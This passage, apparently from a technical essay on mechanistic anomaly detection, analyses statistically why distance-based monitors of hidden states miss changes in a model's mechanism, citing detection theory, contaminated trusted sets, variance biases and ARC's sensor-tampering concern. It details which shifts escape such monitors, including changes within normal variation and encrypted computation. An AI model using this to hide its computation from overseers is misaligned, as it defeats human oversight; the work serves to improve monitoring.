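| 20 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

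The whole-vector score reaches even odds when one direction shifts by about 14.6 standard deviations. Shifting nine directions by five standard deviations each adds 225 to the sum and gives slightly better than even odds.

The even-odds shift grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of dimensions. It is 9.7 standard deviations in 768 dimensions, the size of RoBERTa's hidden states, and 20.6 in 16,384. For a test based on the largest coordinate, the corresponding shifts are 4.3 and 5.0, so extra dimensions make that test only slightly less sensitive.

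Ren and colleagues ran a simulation that we can use to check these formulas. They drew points in 1,024 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Normal points belonged to one of two classes, centred at −1 and +1 in the first dimension, and anomalous points were centred at −3 and +3. An anomalous point was typically eight standard deviations from the centre of the nearer class. A plot of the first dimension alone clearly separated normal from anomalous points, but the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.831. The calculation above predicts 0.834 and implies that a threshold with 1% false positives would catch only about 18% of the anomalies.

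In the team's CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC peaked at 0.797 when the distance included only the 76 highest-variance directions. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.750, the AUROC of the full distance.

### When adding up squares is the right thing to do

The whole-vector score is not simply a bad test. Statisticians have studied the same problem for decades in another form, where they must decide from many noisy measurements whether any of the true values are nonzero. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) treat it for linear regression in *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives*. The whitened hidden state corresponds to their simplest case, in which each measurement is a true value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance one.

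Here the sum of squares has a strong guarantee. Among all tests with the same false-positive rate, it has the best worst-case power against shifts of at least a given length. Someone who knows nothing about a shift except its length cannot do better in the worst case, and that worst case is a shift spread about evenly over all the coordinates. (The same property makes the score sensitive to small shifts in every direction at once, which a change of style can produce.)

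Changing the weights doesn't easily fix the problem either. In *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T^2 Test for High-Dimensional Means*, Li, Qiu and Li (2017) compared tests that multiply the data by some power of the covariance matrix and then sum the squares, a family that includes the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. They showed that, under certain conditions, full whitening with a known covariance gives the best power in the family. But dilution comes from summing so many terms, and changing the exponent on the variances doesn't reduce their number.

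The sum loses its advantage once there is reason to think that the shift is sparse, meaning that it affects only a few coordinates. Suppose S of the p coordinates shift by A standard deviations each. The score then rises by S × A², against a spread proportional to √p. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how S compares with √p, which is 64 for p = 4,096:

- If at least about √p coordinates shift, the sum of squares is essentially optimal. No test can succeed on shifts much smaller than those it needs.
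- If fewer shift, the sum needs A to grow as a power of p, while other tests need it to grow only like √(log p).

The square root arises because a shift of about one standard deviation in each of √p coordinates raises the total by about √p, which is just enough to matter. With fewer coordinates, each has to shift by more than its ordinary fluctuation before the total moves noticeably, and checking coordinates individually starts to work better. If only one coordinate shifts, detecting it from the sum requires a shift of order p^(1/4), or 8 in this example, while detecting it from the largest coordinate requires about √(2 log p), or 4.1. These formulas give only growth rates. At a 1% false-positive rate, the shift that gives an even chance of detection is 14.6 for the sum and 4.7 for the largest coordinate.

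### Higher criticism

Neither test is ideal for some numbers of shifted coordinates between one and 64. There may be too few shifted coordinates to move the sum, and each may shift too little to stand out as the largest. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses a test for this range, based on an idea that John Tukey taught at Princeton in 1976. Tukey illustrated the idea with a story about a psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

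The test turns this remark into a score. For each coordinate, it computes a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least that large on a normal input. It then compares the share of p-values below some level α with the share that chance would produce, which is α itself, and takes the largest standardized excess over a range of levels:

HC = max over α of √p × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

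A simple version uses a single cut-off. Of 4,096 normally distributed coordinates, 1.9 on average lie more than 3.5 standard deviations from zero. Only about 0.35% of normal inputs have seven or more, so a detector could flag any input that does. The table compares this count with the other two tests, each set to 1% false positives.

| Shifted coordinates | Whole-vector score | Largest coordinate | Seven or more beyond 3.5 |
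|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by 5 standard deviations | 2% | 62% | 1% |
| 20, by 3 each | 36% | 59% | 73% |
| 64, by 2 each | 67% | 20% | 42% |

The count does best in the middle row despite its lower false-positive rate. The full higher-criticism test uses many cut-offs, so nobody has to guess the right one beforehand, but this requires a higher threshold.

Donoho and Jin proved that as the number of coordinates, p, grows, higher criticism succeeds wherever any test can, except exactly on the boundary of detectability. If p^(1−β) coordinates each shift by √(2r log p), with β between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible when r exceeds β − 1/2 for β up to 3/4, or (1 − √(1 − β))² for larger β. The largest-coordinate test needs r to exceed the second threshold for all β in this range. It is therefore as good as higher criticism when no more than about p^(1/4) coordinates shift, which is 8 out of 4,096,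 and worse when between 8 and 64 shift. Donoho and Jin also show that Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails in this whole range because, as with a sum of squares, too few coordinates change to affect the total over all of them.

These theorems hold in the limit of many coordinates, and 4,096 is not many by their standards. According to the formulas, the smallest detectable shift in 23 coordinates is 1.44 standard deviations for the best test and 1.58 for a test based on the largest coordinate, a difference that hardly matters in practice. Donoho and Jin note that the required sample sizes can become enormous close to the boundary. With a million coordinates, of which a thousand shift by about 1.2, the standardized excess at the most informative cut-off averages only 1.64, while the maximum over all cut-offs is typically around 2.3 on purely normal data.

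Higher criticism is harder to use with a strict threshold because one very small p-value can make the score very large, even on normal data. The smallest p-value alone pushes the score above 10 about 1% of the time. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a variant that ignores p-values below 1/p. Arias-Castro and colleagues ran simulations with 10,000 coordinates and found higher criticism competitive at every level of sparsity they tried. In the same simulations, the sum of squares outperformed the largest coordinate by the time 100 coordinates shifted.

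A detector can also combine a sum-type test with a maximum-type test. *High-Dimensional Hettmansperger-Randles Estimator and its Applications* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the two statistics become independent as the dimension grows, so each adds information the other lacks. In the 4,096-dimension example, running both tests, each with a 0.5% false-positive rate, still catches about 57% of the five-standard-deviation shifts, compared with 62% when only the largest coordinate is tested at a 1% rate.

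### The shift has to line up with the coordinates

The largest-coordinate test outperforms the whole-vector score only when the shift is concentrated in a few whitened coordinates. If a shift of length 5 is spread equally over four coordinates, each moves by 2.5, and the test's catch rate falls from 62% to about 6%. Over 25 coordinates, it falls to 1.3%, below the whole-vector score's 2.0%, which doesn't depend on how the shift is spread. Higher criticism also depends on the choice of coordinates.

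Data can be whitened in more than one coordinate system. One choice is the principal directions, each rescaled to variance one. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) gives another, and Arias-Castro and colleagues use a third, based on a triangular factor of the covariance matrix. All three make the trusted data uncorrelated and give the same sum of squares, but the largest coordinate generally differs between them. A change of mechanism confined to one direction of the hidden state is sparse only in a coordinate system that includes that direction or one close to it. There is no general reason to expect the principal directions of the trusted data to include it.

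Correlation between the stored numbers makes a change in one of them even harder to detect with the diagonal distance. If every pair of the 4,096 numbers has a correlation of 0.1, the average score is still 4,096, but the score's standard deviation rises from 90.5 to 586 because the squares tend to be large or small together. A five-standard-deviation shift in one number still adds only 25.

### Heavy tails and estimated covariances

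Hidden states need not be Gaussian, and how they depart from it matters a good deal. The whitened coordinates may be independent but have heavier tails, or the whole hidden state may be sometimes further from the mean and sometimes nearer. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Long Feng, 2026) describes the second kind as a random radius multiplied by an independent random direction, then stretched to give the distribution its shape. Whitening undoes the stretching, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input equals the squared radius.

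Even slight variation in the radius makes the score much noisier. If the overall variance of the whitened state varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard deviation of the score rises from 90.5 to about 420. The table repeats the example of a five-standard-deviation shift for two heavy-tailed distributions. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. The multivariate t distribution with ten degrees of freedom has a varying radius, although it looks nearly Gaussian in any single direction.

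| Trusted data after whitening | Known direction and sign | Largest coordinate | Whole-vector score | Shift for even odds with the whole-vector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 99.6% | 62% | 2.0% | 14.6 |
| Independent Laplace | 98% | 1% | 1.5% | 18.6 |
| Multivariate t, ten degrees of freedom | 99% | about 5% | 1.0% | about 96 |

The test along a known direction loses little power in either case. The largest-coordinate test loses much more in both, because its threshold depends on the most extreme of 4,096 values. For Laplace data, that threshold is 9.1 standard deviations, compared with 4.7 for Gaussian data. Donoho and Jin found that higher criticism still reaches the best possible detection boundary for independent coordinates with tails of this kind, whereas the maximum falls short of it at every level of sparsity between one coordinate and √p. However, they computed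 p-values from the true distribution, and a builder who computed them from a Gaussian would get far too many false alarms.

The whole-vector score does worst when the radius varies from input to input. Many of the methods Feng surveys cancel the radius by dividing each deviation by its length. If a detector did this after whitening, every input would have the same sum of squares, so the detector would have to test individual directions.

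Estimating the covariance weakens the score further, even with Gaussian data and more examples than dimensions. With the earlier 5,000 trusted examples in 4,096 dimensions, the scores of new inputs have a standard deviation of about 1,180. A five-standard-deviation shift typically adds 138 to the score, which is 12% of the scores' standard deviation, compared with 28% when the covariance is known. If the builder sets the threshold on fresh inputs, an input must shift by about 23 standard deviations, instead of 14.6, to have an even chance of exceeding it.

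More generally, the noise grows relative to the signal by a factor of about 1/√(1 − d/n) for n examples in d dimensions. The factor is 2.4 in this example, 1.4 with twice as many examples as dimensions, and 1.05 with ten times as many. Hotelling's test, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare group averages, has the same weakness. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) cites a 1996 result by Bai and Saranadasa that the test has very low power unless the examples far outnumber the dimensions.

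### How large a change in a quiet direction must be

The exact Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so a large enough change in a low-variance direction will always show up.

The shift required for detection is the same in every direction when measured in standard deviations. With 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian data, a known covariance and a 1% false positive rate, the score detects 50% of shifts of 14.6 standard deviations, 90% at 18.4 and 99% at 21. A 50% detection rate requires a shift of 1.46 units in a direction with a variance of 0.01 and 146 units in one with a variance of 100, though shrinkage narrows that gap.

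The derivation doesn't show whether real changes of mechanism are this large, which has to be measured. The ideal detector will flag a new mechanism that shifts a nearly constant direction by twenty standard deviations, but it misses a shift of ten 89% of the time, even though no trusted input would plausibly move that far.

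## Changes that stay within normal variation

The calculations so far concerned changes that push a hidden state to values that trusted inputs almost never produce. A different mechanism can also leave the state at values that trusted inputs often produce, and then even a test along the right direction may detect nothing unusual.

### A shift along a high-variance direction

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and one direction of its hidden state holds the answer. The state lies near +10 along this direction when the model is about to write "yes" and near −10 when it is about to write "no", with a standard deviation of 1 around each value. If the trusted inputs split evenly between the two answers, the mean along this direction is 0 and the variance is 10² + 1 = 101.

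The Mahalanobis distance divides squared deviations by this variance, which is 101 here and comes almost entirely from the difference between the "yes" and "no" answers. A new mechanism that adds 5 units moves the state away from its cluster by five times the cluster's spread, but it raises the average squared distance by only 25/101, or about 0.25. To have an even chance of being detected, a change must reach 14.6 standard deviations, which is about 147 units here, more than seven times the distance between "yes" and "no".

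This happens partly because the detector uses a single mean. It treats two tight clusters as one wide cloud centred at 0, where no trusted input lies. A state at 0 is ten spreads from either cluster, yet it adds nothing to the score, less than a normal input does. Using a separate mean for each cluster would fix this, as would measuring the distance to the nearest trusted examples. Neither helps when the change moves the state from one cluster to the other.

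### A normal value on the wrong input

Suppose the usual computation would write "no" (−10) on some input, but a different mechanism writes "yes" (+10). The state is then 20 times the within-cluster spread away from the value expected for this input. Yet its value along this direction adds only 10²/101, or about 0.99, to the squared distance, the same as a normal input at the centre of either cluster. The two mechanisms give the same distribution of scores along this direction, so the AUROC is 0.5. More trusted data would not change this, because +10 is a common value among normal inputs.

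The value is typical marginally (over all inputs together) but not conditionally (for this particular input). Medical researchers have worked on the same distinction for years. *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (2008) describes methods for detecting treatment decisions that are unusual for a patient's condition, based on the records of past patients. The alert system in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) learns under what conditions clinicians usually order each medication or laboratory test, and flags orders that depart from the pattern. An order for a common drug can therefore raise an alert if the patient has no condition that calls for it.

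In the notation of *MCODE* (2015), a conditional outlier has a low P(y | x), while ordinary detectors flag cases with a low P(y) or P(x, y). An ordinary detector may therefore flag a correctly diagnosed patient only because the disease is rare. It may also miss a wrong label on an image with a common theme, as *Detection of Abnormal Input-Output Associations* (2017) points out, because the image has many more dimensions than the label.

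A hidden state usually contains some information about the question as well as the answer, so a whole-vector score may detect a mismatch between them. Suppose a second direction encodes the evidence, near +10 when it supports "yes" and near −10 when it supports "no", again with a spread of 1. On trusted inputs the two directions have a correlation of 0.99, as in the earlier example of a broken correlation. An input with evidence at −10 and answer at +10 therefore adds 200 to the full Mahalanobis distance, while a matching pair adds about 1.

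The evidence contributes 0.99 of the 200, because −10 is an ordinary value for it. The other 199 is the squared gap between the answer and its best linear prediction from the evidence, divided by the usual variance of that gap. A test of this gap alone would catch practically every mismatch. In 4,096 dimensions, the whole-vector score catches only about 44% of mismatches at a 1% false-positive rate, because it adds the gap's contribution to the fluctuations of thousands of other directions.

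Regularization makes this worse. If these were the only two directions, 10% shrinkage would reduce the 200 to about 18. The diagonal distance still gives a mismatch the same score as a match.

Even the full covariance captures only linear relations between pairs of directions. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when two facts are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise. Three directions encode the two facts and the answer, each as +10 or −10. The facts are independent, and each is true half the time. Trusted inputs produce only the four combinations with the right answer. But no two directions are correlated, so the Mahalanobis distance gives all eight possible combinations the same score of 2.97, including the four with the wrong answer.

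To test the answer conditionally, the detector's builder must know which direction holds it and predict what the usual mechanism would have written there. The prediction must be based on something the new mechanism hasn't changed, such as an earlier layer. If the new mechanism changes how the model reads the evidence, both directions may move to +10 together, and the hidden state then looks like an ordinary "yes". Methods that compare mechanisms instead of states try to avoid this problem.

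### When the trusted set already contains the change

A trusted set may include some inputs that the model handled by the mechanism the detector is meant to catch. These inputs shift the mean towards themselves and increase the variance along the direction in which they differ. If a share p of the trusted inputs lies s standard deviations from the rest, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 1 + p(1 − p)s². For p below one half, an input handled by the new mechanism then adds less than (1 − p)/p to the score on average, however large s is. This limit is 99 if p is 1%, and 9 if p is 10%.

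The table gives the effect for a shift of 20 standard deviations in one of 4,096 dimensions. It assumes Gaussian fluctuations, exactly known variances and a threshold that 1% of normal inputs exceed.

| Share of trusted inputs with the new mechanism | Average contribution of a new-mechanism input | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 401 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 286 | 77% |
| 0.5% | 133 | 19% |
| 1% | 79 | 7% |
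| 10% | 8.8 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

The 0.5% row corresponds to one contaminated example in a trusted set of 200, the size Min and colleagues used. At 50%, the trusted set is the two-cluster example, with "yes" and "no" 20 spreads apart. The same widening is useful when the added inputs are harmless. For example, adding 20 Swahili conversations reduced false alarms from Feng and colleagues' monitor.

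Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, accidentally found a contaminated trusted set while studying a model that classifies scanned documents. The study's main detector ran the model once normally and 25 times with different attention heads switched off. Instead of reading raw hidden states, it summarised the effect on the model's embedding (its internal summary of the document) in a signature of 77 numbers. These included how far the embedding moved each time and how far it lay from the centres of the known classes. The detector scored each signature by its Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, fitted to the signatures of trusted documents.

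The detector was supposed to flag memos as unfamiliar, but the model had learned to classify memos in training, and the trusted set contained them. Balachandran then removed the memos from the training data and the trusted set and retrained the model. The table gives the AUROC before and after, averaged over five training runs.

| | Memos in the trusted set | Memos removed, model retrained |
|---|---|---|
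| Mahalanobis distance on the 77-number signatures | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Supervised linear reader of the signatures | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The supervised reader is a linear classifier trained on labeled memos and normal documents. Because it needs labels, it couldn't be deployed against unknown anomalies, but it tests whether the signatures contain the information needed to tell the two apart. With memos in the trusted set, the classifier separated them from normal documents perfectly, but the unsupervised detector still ranked memos as more normal than the normal documents.

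Removing the memos and retraining the model changes both the model and the data used to fit the detector. To separate the two effects, Balachandran ran 20 comparisons on image classifiers, changing only the fitting data and keeping the model and the supposedly anomalous classes fixed. On embeddings, the better of the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 when the fitting data included those classes, and between 0.81 and 1.00 when it did not. Removing the classes helped less on the 77-number signatures, where the AUROC for five classes rose from between 0.40 and 0.61 to between 0.52 and 0.78. Contamination of the trusted set therefore explains much of the failure, but full recovery on the signatures also seems to require retraining.

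Balachandran offers a proposition to explain the gap between the two kinds of reader. If normal and anomalous inputs differ only in their means, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the length of the whitened shift but not on its direction, because whitened data is symmetric. A detector fitted only to normal data has no information about which direction separates the two groups, whereas the supervised reader learns it from the labels.

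However, the proposition can't explain an AUROC of 0.326. When the covariance is the same, any shift raises the average score, so the AUROC cannot fall below 0.5. The memos must also have been closer to the fitted centre than the normal test documents, or less spread out, which is plausible for one tight cluster inside a broad trusted set.

A smaller gap remained without contamination. In 19 clean settings, the supervised reader scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and the unsupervised detectors nearly always scored lower. The gap was largest for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a subject absent from the training data. On those posts, the supervised reader scored 0.882 and the best unsupervised detector scored 0.595.

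### Why less whitening can help

Balachandran also measured how the difference between the average normal and anomalous signatures was distributed across directions. In four settings, the 10% of directions with the highest variance accounted for 86% to 94% of the squared difference. The 10% with the lowest variance accounted for at most 0.5%, but they contributed 9% to 27% of the increase in the Mahalanobis score, which divides by the variances.

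The study then shrank the covariance in steps, from full whitening to an ordinary Euclidean distance between standardized signatures. Four of six settings did better with the Euclidean distance, by up to 0.08 AUROC, and two did worse, by 0.01 and 0.03.

Balachandran concludes that whitening gives too much weight to directions that contain mostly noise. The 86% to 94% is weaker evidence than it looks because it is in raw units. A direction with more variance will hold more of the squared difference even if every direction shifts by the same number of standard deviations. In that case, a tenth of the directions would supply a tenth of the increase in the score. The lowest-variance tenth supplied about that much or more, so its directions carried some signal. The study's other explanation, errors in the smallest estimated variances, is more convincing.

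Dilution can have the same effect even when every variance is known exactly. Suppose 10 directions have a variance of 100 and 1,000 have a variance of 1, and a new mechanism shifts one of the 10 by five standard deviations. This adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is 0.56 times the ordinary spread of that score. It adds 2,500 to the squared Euclidean distance, or 5.6 times the spread, because the 1,000 low-variance directions contribute little to the Euclidean fluctuations. If a low-variance direction shifts by five standard deviations instead, the Euclidean increase is only 0.06 times the spread, while the Mahalanobis increase is still 0.56 times. Whitening less is therefore useful only if the change is likely to lie in a high-variance direction.

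*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, using the same covariance for every class. This is the model behind the class-based Mahalanobis distance. They then moved the covariance gradually towards the identity matrix. With each step, the model described ordinary images less accurately but became better at detecting images of unfamiliar classes.

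The result is possible because the best description of normal data need not be the best detector. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample, in which normal values have mean 0, anomalous values have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Distance from the true centre, 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the centre is moved far to the left, the model describes the normal data very poorly, but the distance now increases with the value, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. The second detector does better because it uses the fact that anomalies lie to the right, which can't be learned from the normal data.

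The same problem arises with many dimensions. When Li and colleagues used the anomalous images to help choose how many principal directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one of the models, the directions that worked best for one collection of anomalous images made detection worse on others. Less whitening doesn't always help either, since Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the Mahalanobis distance was better than the Euclidean distance at detecting house numbers.

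### The same hidden state from different mechanisms

No choice of weights helps if the features of normal and anomalous inputs overlap completely. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because nothing in the training task required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

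In the extreme case, two mechanisms produce exactly the same hidden state, so any function of that state, including a distance or a supervised classifier, gives the same score for both. The two routes from Dallas to Austin could in principle produce the same state at a late layer, with no information about Texas remaining.

Different prompts practically never produce identical states, though. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about a model's architecture and training, different prompts produce different last-token states with probability one. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of states from 100,000 prompts in each of several models and found no identical pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

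For a fixed model, the last-token state therefore identifies the prompt in principle, and the prompt determines the whole computation. But a detector has to score new prompts, and it can do so only if the two mechanisms produce systematically different states. A weakly represented feature or an encrypted computation might leave almost no such difference. If the whitened states from two mechanisms follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and means a tenth of a standard deviation apart, no test of a single state can have an AUROC above 0.53.

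Looking at an earlier stage of the computation may help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which introduced the diamond in the vault, discusses a mathematical analogy in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a below n, dividing aⁿ by n and checking that the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes for a different reason than primes do. Its prime factors are all different, and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

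A stronger test, Rabin–Miller, can tell 561 from a prime by checking intermediate values. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so the square of 67 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave 1 or −1 could have a square that leaves 1, so 561 must be composite. Checking only 2⁵⁶⁰ would miss this, much as a detector on a late layer can miss a difference that is still present in an earlier layer.

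ARC worries about a worse case, in which two mechanisms are clearly distinct but no efficient procedure can tell which one produced a given output, even with access to the entire computation. It has no example. The closest case is primality, where good tests exist. But the Fermat test was known long before those better tests were found in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them from it automatically. ARC gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected sensor tampering. If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, interpretability research would face the same obstacle as anomaly detection.

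## What fills the variance of hidden states

How badly a distance fails depends partly on what the directions of the hidden state represent. Experiments on small networks and measurements in language models show that a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much it matters to the computation. Plain Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, so it can concentrate on parts of the state that don't decide the model's answer.

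### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to compute two independent features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs. It had a separate output for each, so the two features played the same role in the last step of the computation.

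The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, using a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from the feature's value. In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%. Along the two principal directions with the highest variance, the inputs formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. When the team kept only those two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

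These shares also determine how far the hidden state moves when an answer changes. Because each feature is true about half the time and the regression assigns its whole effect to a single direction, a tenfold difference in variance means that flipping the easy feature moves the state √10, or about 3.2, times as far as flipping the hard one. In the team's interventions, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state flipped the network's answer to that question and left the other answer unchanged. The hard feature needed much smaller additions, which is consistent with the difference in distance.

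A change in the hard answer is therefore harder to detect with the Euclidean distance. The full Mahalanobis distance removes this imbalance, but flipping either answer still produces a value within the normal range, because both values are common on trusted inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues warn that an analysis that disregards variance would introduce another large bias, because many components of the hidden state are noise. The network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer are irrelevant to its behaviour. Whitening gives each of the noise components the same weight as the two dimensions that matter, which causes dilution.

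### Where the imbalance comes from

The order of learning is part of the cause. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and features learned earlier tend to occupy more variance. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard one. Training the hard feature first reduced the gap in variance but did not eliminate it.

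The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to represent a nonlinear feature. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These two ways use different intermediate quantities, and no transformation converts one set exactly into the other. A network that uses several such ways spreads the feature over more directions, with less variance in each. When the team trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four input digits towards its share of the variance, the gap disappeared.

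Rare features also explained less variance. The team compared features that were true in half of the training examples with equally difficult ones that were true in a tenth. Some of the difference is arithmetic, since a yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 when it is true half the time and 0.09 when it is true a tenth of the time. But the rare features also get fewer effective training updates, so the network learns them later. A mechanism that a model seldom uses may also explain less variance for similar reasons.

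Lampinen and colleagues found this imbalance in transformers too, the architecture behind language models. Features that came earlier in the model's output also took up more variance. In sentences generated from a simple grammar, a noun's identity explained far more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there are more nouns to choose from.

The direction of the bias is less consistent. Colour, the easiest feature to learn, accounted for most of the variance in one kind of image network, but another kind represented shape, the hardest, with more variance. In the small networks, training with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units), a common combination, left the hard feature with slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training.

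All these experiments were designed to make the features equally important. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, and simple features may matter more in practice. The 2024 paper cites work by Fel and colleagues on networks trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to be more important to the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed. Variance may therefore partly track importance in real models, and the controlled experiments show only that it does not have to.

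### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of the same separation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result, which decrypts to what the same step would have produced from the original data. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a system can compute systematically on representations designed to hide their content.

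If a model computed under a secure homomorphic encryption scheme, an observer without the key could not efficiently distinguish the encrypted states of one computation from those of another, even with a trained classifier instead of a distance. However, homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and the team suggests that such practical constraints may push trained networks towards simpler representations. Hidden states are therefore not guaranteed to reveal the computation in general, but the example gives little reason to expect this failure in an ordinary language model.

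### A similarity measure that overlooks most directions

Research on comparing networks shows how much a variance-weighted measure can miss. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) studies centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of hidden states are when both come from the same inputs. CKA compares whole representations across a dataset, so it cannot give an anomaly score for a single input.

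The team took the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768-dimensional hidden states, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the lowest variance. They counted the resulting difference as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. They also trained a probe on the remaining components to classify sentences as positive or negative. With all the components, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

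| Measure | Components deleted before the difference was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

CKA showed no difference until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

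The formula for CKA explains this. If λᵢ is the variance of component i, the similarity between the full representation and the truncated one is

√(sum of λᵢ² over the kept components / sum of λᵢ² over all components)

CKA therefore weights each component by the square of its variance. In the earlier example with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, deleting the last two components only lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.99995. The Euclidean distance also underweights low-variance components, but less severely, and the full Mahalanobis distance doesn't underweight them.

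The other two measures illustrate the opposite risk. The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Canonical correlation matches directions whose values rise and fall together, largely regardless of their variance, much as a comparison of whitened data would. Canonical correlation detected the deletions earliest, but it was also very sensitive to the random starting point. In two BERT copies that differed only in their starting point, it placed the seventh layer of one copy further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer of its own copy.

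### Coordinates with extreme values

In language models, a few dimensions of the hidden state can dominate the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these "rogue dimensions" and measured their effect on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. In layers 10 and 11 of the 12-layer XLNet, one dimension out of 768 accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for about 97%.

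A large average value affects cosine similarity, but a detector subtracts the trusted mean and so responds only to variation around it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this variation could also come from very few dimensions. After they removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities computed from the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

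To find out whether the models used these dimensions, the researchers set each one to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions had almost no effect. Their values depended heavily on whether the token was a full stop or the first in the text. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, as the diagonal Mahalanobis distance does, brought the models' similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer.

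Some extreme dimensions do affect a model's predictions, though. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight newer models and found between 4 and 38 dimensions in each that were extreme on at least half of all inputs. Setting the 12 such dimensions in Llama-3-8B to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.2% to 41.8%, while removing 12 random dimensions made almost no difference. With only the 12 extreme dimensions left, the model predicted just 150 distinct tokens across 50,000 passages, mainly common ones such as "in", "and" and the comma.

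These dimensions appear to implement the simple and useful rule of favouring frequent words. The effect varied by model, and removing the extreme dimensions of OPT-13B and Gemma-9B reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A detector on the last layer of Llama-3-8B may therefore partly measure how common the next word is likely to be, which usually has little to do with whether the model is using an abnormal mechanism.

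Hidden states can also contain single values thousands of times larger than their median, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B these values occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557 and varies little relative to its size, with a standard deviation of 141 across texts. More ordinary values in the same hidden state have standard deviations of between 0.3 and 0.6, so the massive activation still has at least 50,000 times their variance.

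The team then set four of these values to zero, which reduced average accuracy on a group of question-answering tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead changed accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. The model's performance therefore depends on the values being large, but hardly at all on how they vary from text to text. A detector keeps only this variation, because it subtracts the mean.

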